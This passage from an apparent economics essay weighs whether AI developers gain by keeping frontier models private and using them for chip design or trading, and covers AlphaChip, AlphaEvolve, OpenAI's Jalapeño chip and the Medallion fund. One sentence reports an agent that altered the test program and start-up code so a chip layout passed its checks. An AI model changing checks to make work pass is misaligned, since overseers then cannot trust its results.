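A developer has this reason to keep its best model private only while nobody else sells one as good. If a rival releases a similar model in June, the private model stops being an advantage then, even if it is never released. The advantage depends on how far the private model is ahead of the best one on sale, and how many months it stays ahead.

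### Long leads, ties and narrow leads

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026), technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz used the size of the gap to predict what developers would do, and described three cases.

1. One or two developers have the best models and a long lead. They should sell access at a high markup.
2. Several developers are roughly tied. They should sell products built on their models, because competition will push down the price of access.
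3. A developer has a narrow lead. It may do best to withhold its newest model and use it to build products that competitors with older models can't match.

Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in the third position. Competition from Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese models that anyone can download had ended the idea that one or two companies would reach superhuman AI alone and sell it at a vast markup. He expected profits to go to the companies with the best products and to the owners of the computers needed to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold programming tools and other products, so they would compete with some of their customers anyway.

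Arrow's table supports Kantrowitz's first case. A developer with no close rivals can charge a monopoly price without first learning anyone else's business. But a long lead also gives the developer time to acquire complementary assets, just as Teece says strong protection does for an inventor. If customers pay far less than the model is worth to them, the developer with the longest lead could have the most to gain from using the model privately. Kantrowitz's first case therefore depends on whether the developer can charge a high enough price.

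The problem with the third case is that building a product uses up part of the developer's head start. Winter points out that a head start is worth the profit per period multiplied by the time before imitators arrive. If a developer is four months ahead and needs three months to build a product, it has one month in which nobody can match it. The plan works better if customers won in that month tend to stay after rivals catch up, as they often do with business software that is hard to replace.

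Withholding would also be expensive. Kantrowitz wrote that it would probably destroy the revenue developers earn by selling access to their models for use in other companies' software, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. He called the scenario unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rejected it in an interview that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". Altman's statement is some evidence of what OpenAI intended that summer, but it doesn't bind the company, and customers and future shareholders would have wanted to hear it.

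Developers have options other than selling to everyone or to nobody. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI while competing with some of the buyers. Such a company may try to hold those buyers back by means other than price, for example by giving them slower service. The incentive is strongest when a customer has built its product around the features of one model. It weakens when customers can switch easily, and many now use software that sends each request to whichever developer's model suits it.

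Relying on one's own model also has a drawback. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares separate firms with a single firm that both develops and uses a model. The combined firm pays itself no licence fee, so it has more reason to invest in adapting its work to the model, and it carries that experience into the next period. But if it has committed to its own model, it can't switch when a newcomer offers one that is cheaper to adapt. A developer that built a drug business and a trading desk around its own model would have to keep using it even when a rival's was better.

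### What a private model could earn

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, lists businesses, consumers, governments and internal use as the four markets for AI. Gertz and Kilcrease count two kinds of internal use, building the next model and making money indirectly in other fields. For instance, Meta and Google could target their advertising better, and a developer whose model was good at picking shares might reasonably make the trades itself instead of selling access.

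Altman described this idea in 2019, when OpenAI had no plans for revenue. He said the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. Gertz and Kilcrease also mention DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that began as a side project of a firm that used AI for trading. That firm was trading before it had a leading general model, so DeepSeek is a better example of trading funding AI than of AI funding itself through trading.

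None of this shows that internal use already earns much. Gertz and Kilcrease describe it as a plausible strategy, and report that people in the industry generally expect sales to businesses to become the largest source of revenue. However, their paper also notes that a new model can command a good price for only a short time, which makes private use look more attractive. Within a few months, a rival usually releases a better model and somebody gives away one that is about as good. A developer that doesn't sell a model for its first three months therefore misses much of the period when it could charge a good price, but the lost revenue may be smaller than the model's training cost would suggest.

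In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the incentives for developers to keep their best models to become much stronger. They work mainly at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Their first reason is that a sufficiently good model could replace a developer's AI researchers, who are its most expensive employees. If a company could expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, they argue, its income from selling access might soon look small in comparison. Their second is that competitors can use any model they can buy. If the first company to reach a certain level of AI wins most of the market, each company has a reason to keep its best model, and even news of it, from the others.

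The first reason supports using the model internally but doesn't by itself support withholding it, since the company could use copies of the model and also sell access. It becomes a reason to withhold when computing power is so scarce that serving each customer means running one fewer automated researcher. The second reason supports withholding only if research with the model produces a lasting lead.

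### Which models developers have held back

Every model spends some time inside the company before anyone else can use it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a voice-copying system, more than a year before showing it to the public. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. If that is true, the private lead did Anthropic little visible good, because OpenAI released its chatbot first and ChatGPT became the product that introduced most people to AI.

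The gap between internal and public models can be in quality as well as time. Training public models to refuse dangerous requests often makes them somewhat less capable, so a company's staff may have a stronger version of a model it already sells. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google has an internal programming assistant trained on its own private data. Google also sells other versions of the same family of models, so it has a private advantage without giving up customers.

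Safety testing, high running costs and a wish to stay ahead of rivals can all lead a company to hold a model back. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to tell these reasons apart.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It released GPT-5 in August but planned to keep the mathematics model back for months. The model may have been unfinished or too expensive to offer to millions of people, or OpenAI may not have wanted rivals to study a new method. According to AI Frontiers, companies have a growing incentive to keep models from competitors, because the models could speed up the competitors' research.

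Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos was clearer. In April 2026 the company announced that the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws that attackers could have used, and decided against a public release. Gertz and Kilcrease treat this as evidence that the risk of misuse had become real. There is a plain safety reason not to sell the public a tool for breaking into computers. Withholding the model might also have saved money or slowed competitors, and a company could use such a warning to disguise a commercial decision, but there is no comparable evidence that Anthropic was trying to earn more by using the model itself.

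A few months later, the US government was making some of these decisions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. A similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a limited group, after the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress. We can learn almost nothing from these restrictions about whether withholding a model benefits the developer, because the developers did not choose them.

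The reaction to the delays is more informative. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called them "hugely bearish" for investors. The order stopped sales but left the company with its model, so it should have worried investors less if they thought a leading model was worth more inside the company than on sale. Kedrosky's reaction suggests that investors valued these companies mainly for what they could sell, though he is only one investor and was also worried about future government control.

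A delay gives the developer a head start, whatever the reason for it. If an order stops sales but lets employees keep using the model, the company gets several months of exclusive use. But so far, none of these cases is a clear example of a developer keeping a finished model off the market because it expected to earn more by using it privately.

### How much would private use have to earn?

A rough calculation shows how large those private earnings would need to be. Suppose that a developer sells $60 billion of AI services a year and spends half of that on running its models for customers. The other $30 billion helps to pay for salaries, research and the next training run. (These are round, invented figures, but anyone can replace them with a real company's.)

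If the developer stopped selling completely, private use would have to bring in an extra $30 billion a year to replace the lost profit. That figure assumes a 50% margin on sales. It would be $18 billion at a 30% margin and $42 billion at 70%. Only the extra income counts, because the developer could design chips and trade while still selling access.

Withholding only the newest model costs much less, because customers can go on paying for the old one. The loss is

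profit given up = yearly sales × margin × share at risk × fraction of a year

The share at risk is the part of the profit that depends on having the newest model on sale.

| Choice | Share at risk | Time | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all sales | 100% | 1 year | $30 billion |
| Withhold the newest model briefly | 20% | 4 months | $2 billion |
| The same, and customers worth 5% of profit leave for the following year | 20%, then 5% | 4 months, then 1 year | $3.5 billion |
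| Withhold it until rivals have clearly better models on sale | 50% | 1 year | $15 billion |

A brief delay in selling its best model costs a developer a fifteenth as much as leaving the market, so a developer is far more likely to delay than to leave. The cost grows faster than the delay because most customers have nothing much better to switch to in the first few months. Once a rival offers something clearly better, customers start to leave, and some won't come back.

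The share at risk is the hardest number to estimate, and a long lead affects it in two ways. Fewer customers leave, because even the developer's old model may be the best on sale. But customers would also have paid more for the new model, so the developer gives up a larger markup. A developer short of computers loses less by withholding its model if the machines that would have served customers can do something more valuable inside the company.

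A developer that believed in a winner-takes-all race would also count the value of a better chance of winning. Suppose lasting dominance would be worth $1 trillion, and a four-month delay would raise the developer's chance of it by one percentage point. The delay would then be worth $10 billion on average, several times its cost. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1 billion and wouldn't pay. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance, so two well-informed executives could do the same calculation and come to opposite decisions.

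The gain from being a model's only user also varies between fields. A profitable trade can disappear when other people find it with their own models, so a trader has a strong reason for secrecy, although trading profits have other limits. A political campaign would prefer that its opponents didn't have the same tool for writing messages. But a processor that halves a company's electricity bill will keep doing so even if every airline and hospital can use the model that designed it. In chip design, the only customers who could do the developer much harm are rival chip designers and rival AI developers.

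A developer could sell its best model to everyone except its competitors. It would keep most of its revenue and much of the advantage of withholding the model. But it would have to stop those competitors from getting access through somebody else's account, and some of its other customers would wonder whether they would be refused next.

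## How much can AI chip design add to a developer's lead?

Of the four uses in the January story, chip design is the most direct way to build a better model. A large developer may spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so it can use a better chip itself without finding customers for it. Much of the design work also gives AI the quick, checkable feedback it needs.

When OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026, it advertised this loop as a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to more capable models, which lead to better products, which bring in revenue for the next generation of infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026). In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, adds that AI progress compounds fastest when the entire system improves together. Both statements would fit Hanson's business plan for UberTool. The speed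 of such a loop depends on how much of the time needed to make a chip is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for factories.

### From a specification to a working chip

A chip starts as a specification, which sets out what it should compute, how fast, and with how much power. In logic design, engineers write code, often in a language called Verilog, that describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Other engineers verify the code by simulating it and looking for errors. Software then converts the code into a list of small standard circuits called cells, and physical designers choose where everything goes (placement) and where the wires run (routing). Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

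Manufacturing takes months, because the factory builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. The next step for an AI chip is packaging, which involves mounting the processor beside stacks of fast memory and connecting the two. The first samples go back to the designers, who test them, write software for them and fix any faults before ordering large numbers.

AI can help at every stage before tape-out. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes how a person and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) divided the work of designing a small processor. The person set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the results and decided when to stop. The agents wrote, tested and improved the code, using measurements from a reprogrammable chip. After tape-out, AI can still help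 with testing and software, but it can't do much to speed up wafer manufacturing.

### How AlphaChip works

AI's best-known success in chip design is in placement, which is also the subject of its longest-running dispute. In June 2021, Google researchers published a placement method in *Nature* that they later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The hard part of placement is positioning the macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. A chip can have hundreds of them, with far too many possible arrangements to check.

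Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, explain the procedure. The program divides the chip's area into a grid, and a neural network places the macros on it one at a time. A simpler program then arranges the groups of small cells around them. Only at that point does the network receive a score, which is the negative of this cost:

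cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength is an estimate of how much wire the layout needs, density is how crowded the parts are, and congestion is how many wires compete for the same space. The network repeatedly tries layouts and adjusts itself to make those that score low on these measures more likely. The measures stand in for a layout's real speed and power, which take much longer to work out.

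Engineers can also train the network on other designs first, which is called pre-training. According to the 2021 paper, AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat human experts' layouts on every important measure.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first attack on AlphaChip came from a 2022 Google study known as "Stronger Baselines", which claimed that simulated annealing did better. Annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. The study never appeared in a journal. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that an internal committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. All three worked at Google, and Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini had led the *Nature* paper.

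Cheng and Kahng's group then rebuilt the missing parts of Google's software and reported at a 2023 conference that annealing and human experts outperformed it. In November 2024, Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the earlier studies in an article for *Communications of the ACM*. He accused the Google team of reporting results selectively and publishing work that nobody could reproduce, and suggested that Google might be putting inferior layouts into its chips to protect the paper's reputation.

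Goldie and colleagues deny all of this. They point out that Markov had co-written "Stronger Baselines" without saying so in his article, and that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the complaints for seven months and, by their account, concluded that little needed correcting. It published an addendum in September 2024.

Their technical objections were more useful. The 2023 study skipped pre-training, so the method started without any prior experience. It used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with Google's 512, and stopped some training runs too early. It also tested the method on older manufacturing processes of 45 and 12 nanometres, whereas Google's chips used 7 or less.

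Cheng and colleagues have since rerun the experiments with most of this changed. They used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, 256 collecting processes, twice the suggested amount of training, and designs for a 7-nanometre process. The new tests covered three designs on three manufacturing processes. Annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on timing in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The results for one of these designs, a four-core processor on the 7-nanometre process, help explain why.

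| Layout | Cost (lower is better) | Wire in the finished layout | Power | Total lateness of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,569 mW | 1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 1,547 mW | 425 ns |
| Human experts | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 1,536 mW | 357 ns |

AlphaChip is trained to improve a score that substitutes for the quality of the finished chip. The human layout has the worst score but is the best on every measure that matters to a customer, and among good layouts the score is a poor predictor of how the chip turns out. Goldie and colleagues reply that such substitutes are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that language models also learn from an imperfect substitute when they are trained to predict the next word.

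AlphaChip also used much more computing time than the alternatives. For the four-core design on an older manufacturing process, it took the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial placement tool from Cadence.

Google's evidence comes from the tensor processing units (TPUs) it designs for AI. In 2020, its engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often, ahead of those from human experts and two commercial programs. AlphaChip beat one program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. I don't think publicity or Markov's theory easily explains this, because a bad layout in a TPU would hurt Google far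 more than an embarrassing paper would.

Both sides could be right, because Google trained its network on TPU blocks and then used it to place more TPU blocks, whereas the outside tests used public processors that look quite different. Nobody outside Google can settle this, because the TPU designs are secret and the licences for commercial tools forbid Google to publish its comparison. Cheng and colleagues also list the benefits of pre-training, and the method's behaviour on very large designs, as open questions. If AlphaChip works mainly on chips like those it has seen, Google's advantage is private content in Hanson's sense. AlphaChip can only place circuits, so even if Google is entirely right about it, that would be little evidence about general models.

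### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, is a clearer case of a developer using a general model on its own machines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a collection of computer programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best go into the next round. The user has to supply the evaluator, so the method works only where a computer can tell good answers from bad ones.

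*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarises how Google tried AlphaEvolve on three parts of its own business. The first was the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning the jobs, and Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

The second was a kernel (a small program for one heavily repeated calculation) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average. Google said this cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time.

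The third was an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's Verilog to remove some redundant logic, which was impressive because engineers had already optimised it heavily. But according to Google's report on AlphaEvolve, the company's ordinary design software also caught the redundancy at a later stage.

These gains are real, and 0.7% of Google's computers is a large number, but the gains are small compared with the computing power developers add by buying more. The hardware result, which is the closest to a self-improving chip, was the smallest of the three.

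### What AI did for OpenAI's chip

OpenAI makes larger claims for Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with the chip company Broadcom. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacturing, in nine months. It believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind.

The nine-month figure leaves out some of the work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI also had experienced engineers, and *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (Axios, 2026) reports that it drew on Broadcom's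 knowledge of connectivity and other areas.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers said that AI had helped to make the Jalapeno chip's matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, 10% smaller than a human baseline. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also reports that they could make major changes up to the day they froze the logic design. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that in this work the models had searched for better settings for components that engineers had already optimised. He said this saved weeks, but that human designers could have found all the same changes.

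AI seems to have helped more with the software. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Its engineers also used the company's GPT-Astra model to get three models that weren't in the original plan running well on the chip within two months.

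### Agents that design whole chips

Several teams in 2026 went further and had an agent do the whole design. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and in twelve hours it produced a layout ready for tape-out without human help. They compare the processor's speed to that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. The agent was weak at reasoning about architecture and understanding timing, and it needed a very precise specification.

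Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that a new version had built an AI inference accelerator in 80 hours. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that turned a written description of a small computer-on-a-chip into a layout with 224,181 cells. The agent ran into repeated errors in the chip's external connections and fixed them by changing the processor, the test program and the start-up code. The finished layout passed every automatic check for manufacturing errors.

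These designs are tiny compared with a leading AI chip, which has many billions of transistors. They are also layouts that have passed only software checks, and a real chip can still fail for reasons the checks miss. But a year earlier, the usual result was a single piece of a circuit. An agent that handles every step matters more than one that excels only at placement, because any step left to people soon becomes the slowest.

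### Faster design, same factory

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

new time = old time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If a chip takes 30 months from the first specification to a working data centre, and 18 of those months are design, then *p* is 0.6. Making design five times faster with AI would cut the 18 months to 3.6, but the other 12 would not change, so the chip would still take 15.6 months.

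| Speed-up | Design | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Design 2 times faster | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Design 5 times faster | 3.6 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Design 10 times faster | 1.8 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Instant design | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Half of design 5 times faster, half unchanged | 10.8 | 12 | 22.8 |

Making chip design instant rather than five times faster saves less than four months. A developer whose AI could design chips instantly would therefore be only slightly ahead of one whose AI made design five times faster.

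Jalapeño's history roughly fits the example. Work began in mid-2024, tape-out came in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to start installing the chip by the end of 2026. The whole process would take about 30 months, including about a year after tape-out. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, so the chip will add little to its total computing before 2027.

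A company can start designing its next chip before it finishes the current one. OpenAI was already well into a second generation and planning a third when it published its first results. With enough teams working in parallel, a company could release a chip every year even if each took three years. Faster design then helps in a different way, by letting engineers settle the details later, when they know more about the models the chip will run.

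### What a better chip is worth

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at full load. OpenAI ran the tests itself on a public benchmark created by SemiAnalysis, which visited OpenAI's laboratory by invitation and confirmed that the chip outperformed those SemiAnalysis had been able to test. The advantage may turn out to be smaller than reported. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*, notes that OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation. The comparison also uses the chips' rated power, which excludes the power used by the rest of the data centre.

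The value of such a gain depends on whether a developer can get more electricity. In an invented example, a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing, including $6 billion on electricity. If power is plentiful, chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt cut the electricity bill by a third, saving $2 billion, or 5% of the computing budget.

If the developer can't get more power at any price, the same chips are worth much more, because they let it do more work at the same sites. This assumes that the new equipment costs as much per watt as the old.

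| Share of power that goes to the new chips | Extra work | What that work would have cost before |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, in the first year | 5% | $2 billion a year |
| 50%, for all inference | 25% | $10 billion a year |
| 100%, for training as well | 50% | $20 billion a year |

The last row does not apply to Jalapeño, because OpenAI did not design it for training. The chip can still help with training indirectly by running models for users, which frees Nvidia chips that would otherwise do that work.

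Most of this value comes from having a chip made for the job, which Google achieved years before language models could help. The part due to AI is smaller. If the matrix unit takes up 30% of a chip, making it 10% smaller frees 3% of the area. If that yields 3% more work per watt across half of the developer's power, the developer gets 1.5% more work, worth $600 million a year. Finishing a month early could be worth more, since a month of the $10 billion gain is about $800 million.

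Those sums are worth having, but whether they give a developer a lead depends on what its rivals have. A rival without the AI-designed improvement would have 1.5% less computing power, and could buy the difference. Even the full 25% would be a lead only over rivals without special chips of their own. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom's 'Jalapeño' AI chip* lists several such chips, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Tesla's AI5.

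### Who else can get the same help

Very little of the technology for AI chip design belongs to one developer. OpenAI says that "the same models served to users" helped with Jalapeño, so a rival could have paid for much of the same help. After AlphaEvolve appeared, other researchers wrote open-source programs that work the same way, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested one of them with both Gemini and a Chinese model that anyone can download. Google has also released AlphaChip's code, and the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has extended it for its own products.

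The companies that sell design software want every chip designer as a customer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites February 2026 announcements by Cadence and Siemens of AI agents for design and verification. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, covers many projects, including ChipNeMo, in which Nvidia adapted language models to its own chip work. If agents make design much cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a chip of their own, and a developer that already has one will lose some of its advantage.

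A developer can keep a finished chip to itself more easily than the tools used to design it. According to Reuters, in TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, only OpenAI will use the Jalapeño chip and its servers. Google, by contrast, rents its TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, which said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them. Google has had its own AI chips for longer than any other leading developer, and it evidently values the rental income more than keeping computing power from its competitors.

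Manufacturing is the hardest part for a developer to keep to itself. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and many others, and a better design does not give OpenAI priority over them. OpenAI has to pay for capacity in advance, like everyone else. However, a more efficient design gets more work out of each wafer, which helps when wafers are scarce.

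Memory is a similar problem. Broadcom buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told Reuters that the surge in demand was holding down Broadcom's profit on custom AI chips. Teece would have expected this, since memory is a complementary asset that other companies control. HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* reports that the two companies plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. At that scale, a long contract for memory could be worth more to OpenAI than another 10% off the matrix unit.

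## Could a developer make its fortune by trading on financial markets?

Trading avoids most of the obstacles that slow chip design. It needs no factory or memory supplier, and a good prediction can make money within seconds. A developer whose model predicted prices better than anyone else's could start with its own money and reinvest the profits. But each successful trade leaves less profit to be made from the same opportunity.

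### Why good predictions earn money, and why the money runs out

Suppose a share costs $100, and careful research would show that it is worth $110. If everyone could learn this for free, buyers would push the price to $110 at once and nobody would profit. But then nobody would pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting it.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a model of this puzzle. Each trader can pay a fixed cost to learn something about a share's value, or try to infer it from the price. Random buying and selling by other people keeps the price from reflecting everything the informed traders know. As more traders pay for research, the price reflects more of what they learn, and each of them gains less. Traders stop paying for research when the extra profit only just covers the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result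 an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

A better AI model makes research cheaper or more accurate. If only the developer has the model, the developer keeps the difference between its costs and everyone else's as profit. That profit shrinks if every trading firm can rent the model.

Keeping the model private doesn't remove the second limit, which is that buying a share pushes up its price. Traders often estimate this with a rule of thumb called the square-root law:

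cost per dollar traded = daily volatility × √(size of the trade ÷ the share's daily trading volume)

In an invented example, a stock's price typically moves by 2% a day, and $1 billion of the stock changes hands daily. A model correctly predicts a 0.3% rise that nobody else expects.

| Size of trade | Predicted gain | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.3% | 0.06% | $2,400 |
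| $10 million | 0.3% | 0.20% | $10,000 |
| $22.5 million | 0.3% | 0.30% | nothing |
| $40 million | 0.3% | 0.40% | −$40,000 |
| $40 million | 0.6% | 0.40% | $80,000 |

The best trade is $10 million, however much cash the developer has. A much better model would increase the developer's profit, as the last row shows. If the predictions were twice as accurate, the best trade would be four times as large and earn twice the profit per dollar, so the profit would be eight times as high.

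The third limit is that other people find the same patterns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that researchers had reported as predictors of share returns. Returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original data. They treat the first drop as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the rest to investors who traded on the research. Returns were higher in shares that were risky and hard to trade, which large traders can use least.

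A developer wouldn't publish its signals, but rivals with similar models and the same public data might find them independently.

### Medallion and the limit on compounding

The Medallion fund is the best evidence that a private edge can last for decades. Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, runs it mainly for its own staff. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, before fees the fund averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. The professor, Bradford Cornell, called Medallion perhaps the ultimate counterexample to the theory that nobody can reliably beat the market. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* summarises Cornell's comparison with a perfect market timer, someone who always moved in and out of shares at the right moment. The timer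 would have earned 39.8% a year, compared with a compounded 63.3% for Medallion, which made thousands of short-term bets.

BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* reports that competitors credit the fund's success to having more and better data and some of the world's most powerful computers. An AI developer has the computers but would have to buy the data or build its own datasets.

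Renaissance keeps Medallion at about $10 billion and pays out the profits every year. At the fund's average annual return of 66% before fees, those profits would be $6.6 billion a year. This figure is rough because the fund was much smaller for part of the period the average covers. If the firm could have reinvested everything at the same rate, $10 billion would have become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance pays out the profits because the same trades wouldn't work with that much more money.

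Renaissance's funds for outside investors are larger than Medallion and have done less well. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 2016 returns after fees of 21.5% and 10.7% for two of them, and 25% for Medallion despite its higher fees. That was a slow year for Medallion, so the gap was narrower than usual. All three funds belonged to the same firm, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't explain the difference.

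Market makers can earn more than Medallion. These firms stand ready to buy and sell all day, and profit from small differences between their buying and selling prices. The largest is Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. It took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Citadel Securities, a competitor, made about $12.2 billion, as Sen (2026) reported for Reuters.

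The next table compares these figures with the finances of the two best-known AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue comes from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and its computing costs from Asianet Newsable (2026), *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. OpenAI's figures come from Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Each developer's yearly rate is one quarter's figure multiplied by four.

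| | Reported | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medallion, 66% on $10 billion | | $6.6 billion |
| Citadel Securities, trading revenue, 2025 | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Jane Street, trading revenue, 2025 | $39.6 billion | $39.6 billion |
| Anthropic, revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure, same quarter | $10 billion | $40 billion |
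| OpenAI, revenue, same quarter | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| OpenAI, operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $44 billion |

A developer that matched Medallion, the most successful fund on record, would earn enough to pay for about two months of Anthropic's computing or to cover OpenAI's losses for about eight weeks. If trading income has a ceiling while computing bills keep rising, it would cover a smaller share of them each year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by 329% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same period of 2025.

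A trading business with Jane Street's revenue could pay for a full year of Anthropic's computing, before salaries and other costs. But market making depends on licences, trading partners, fast connections to exchanges and staff who know each market, which are complementary assets in Teece's sense. Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on long-term investments, among them a stake in Anthropic, so some of it came from the rising value of AI developers rather than from trading.

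The income is unsteady too. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, although it had still made more than $40 billion for the year so far (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Hudson River Trading did better from similar turbulence, making $11.4 billion in revenue and $7.4 billion in profit in the second quarter (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*).

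Lack of capital wouldn't stop a leading developer from trying. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. A much better model might find predictions that Medallion's methods miss, including predictions about the next few years, which a trader can act on gradually without moving prices much. The record of Renaissance's larger funds suggests that profiting from these longer-term predictions is harder, but a model far better than today's might still do it.

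### How well do language models trade?

Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang started much of this research with *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). They gave ChatGPT headlines about companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the share price. They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad news. (Selling short means selling a borrowed share and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls.) The simulated portfolio earned several hundred percent in little more than a year, before trading costs.

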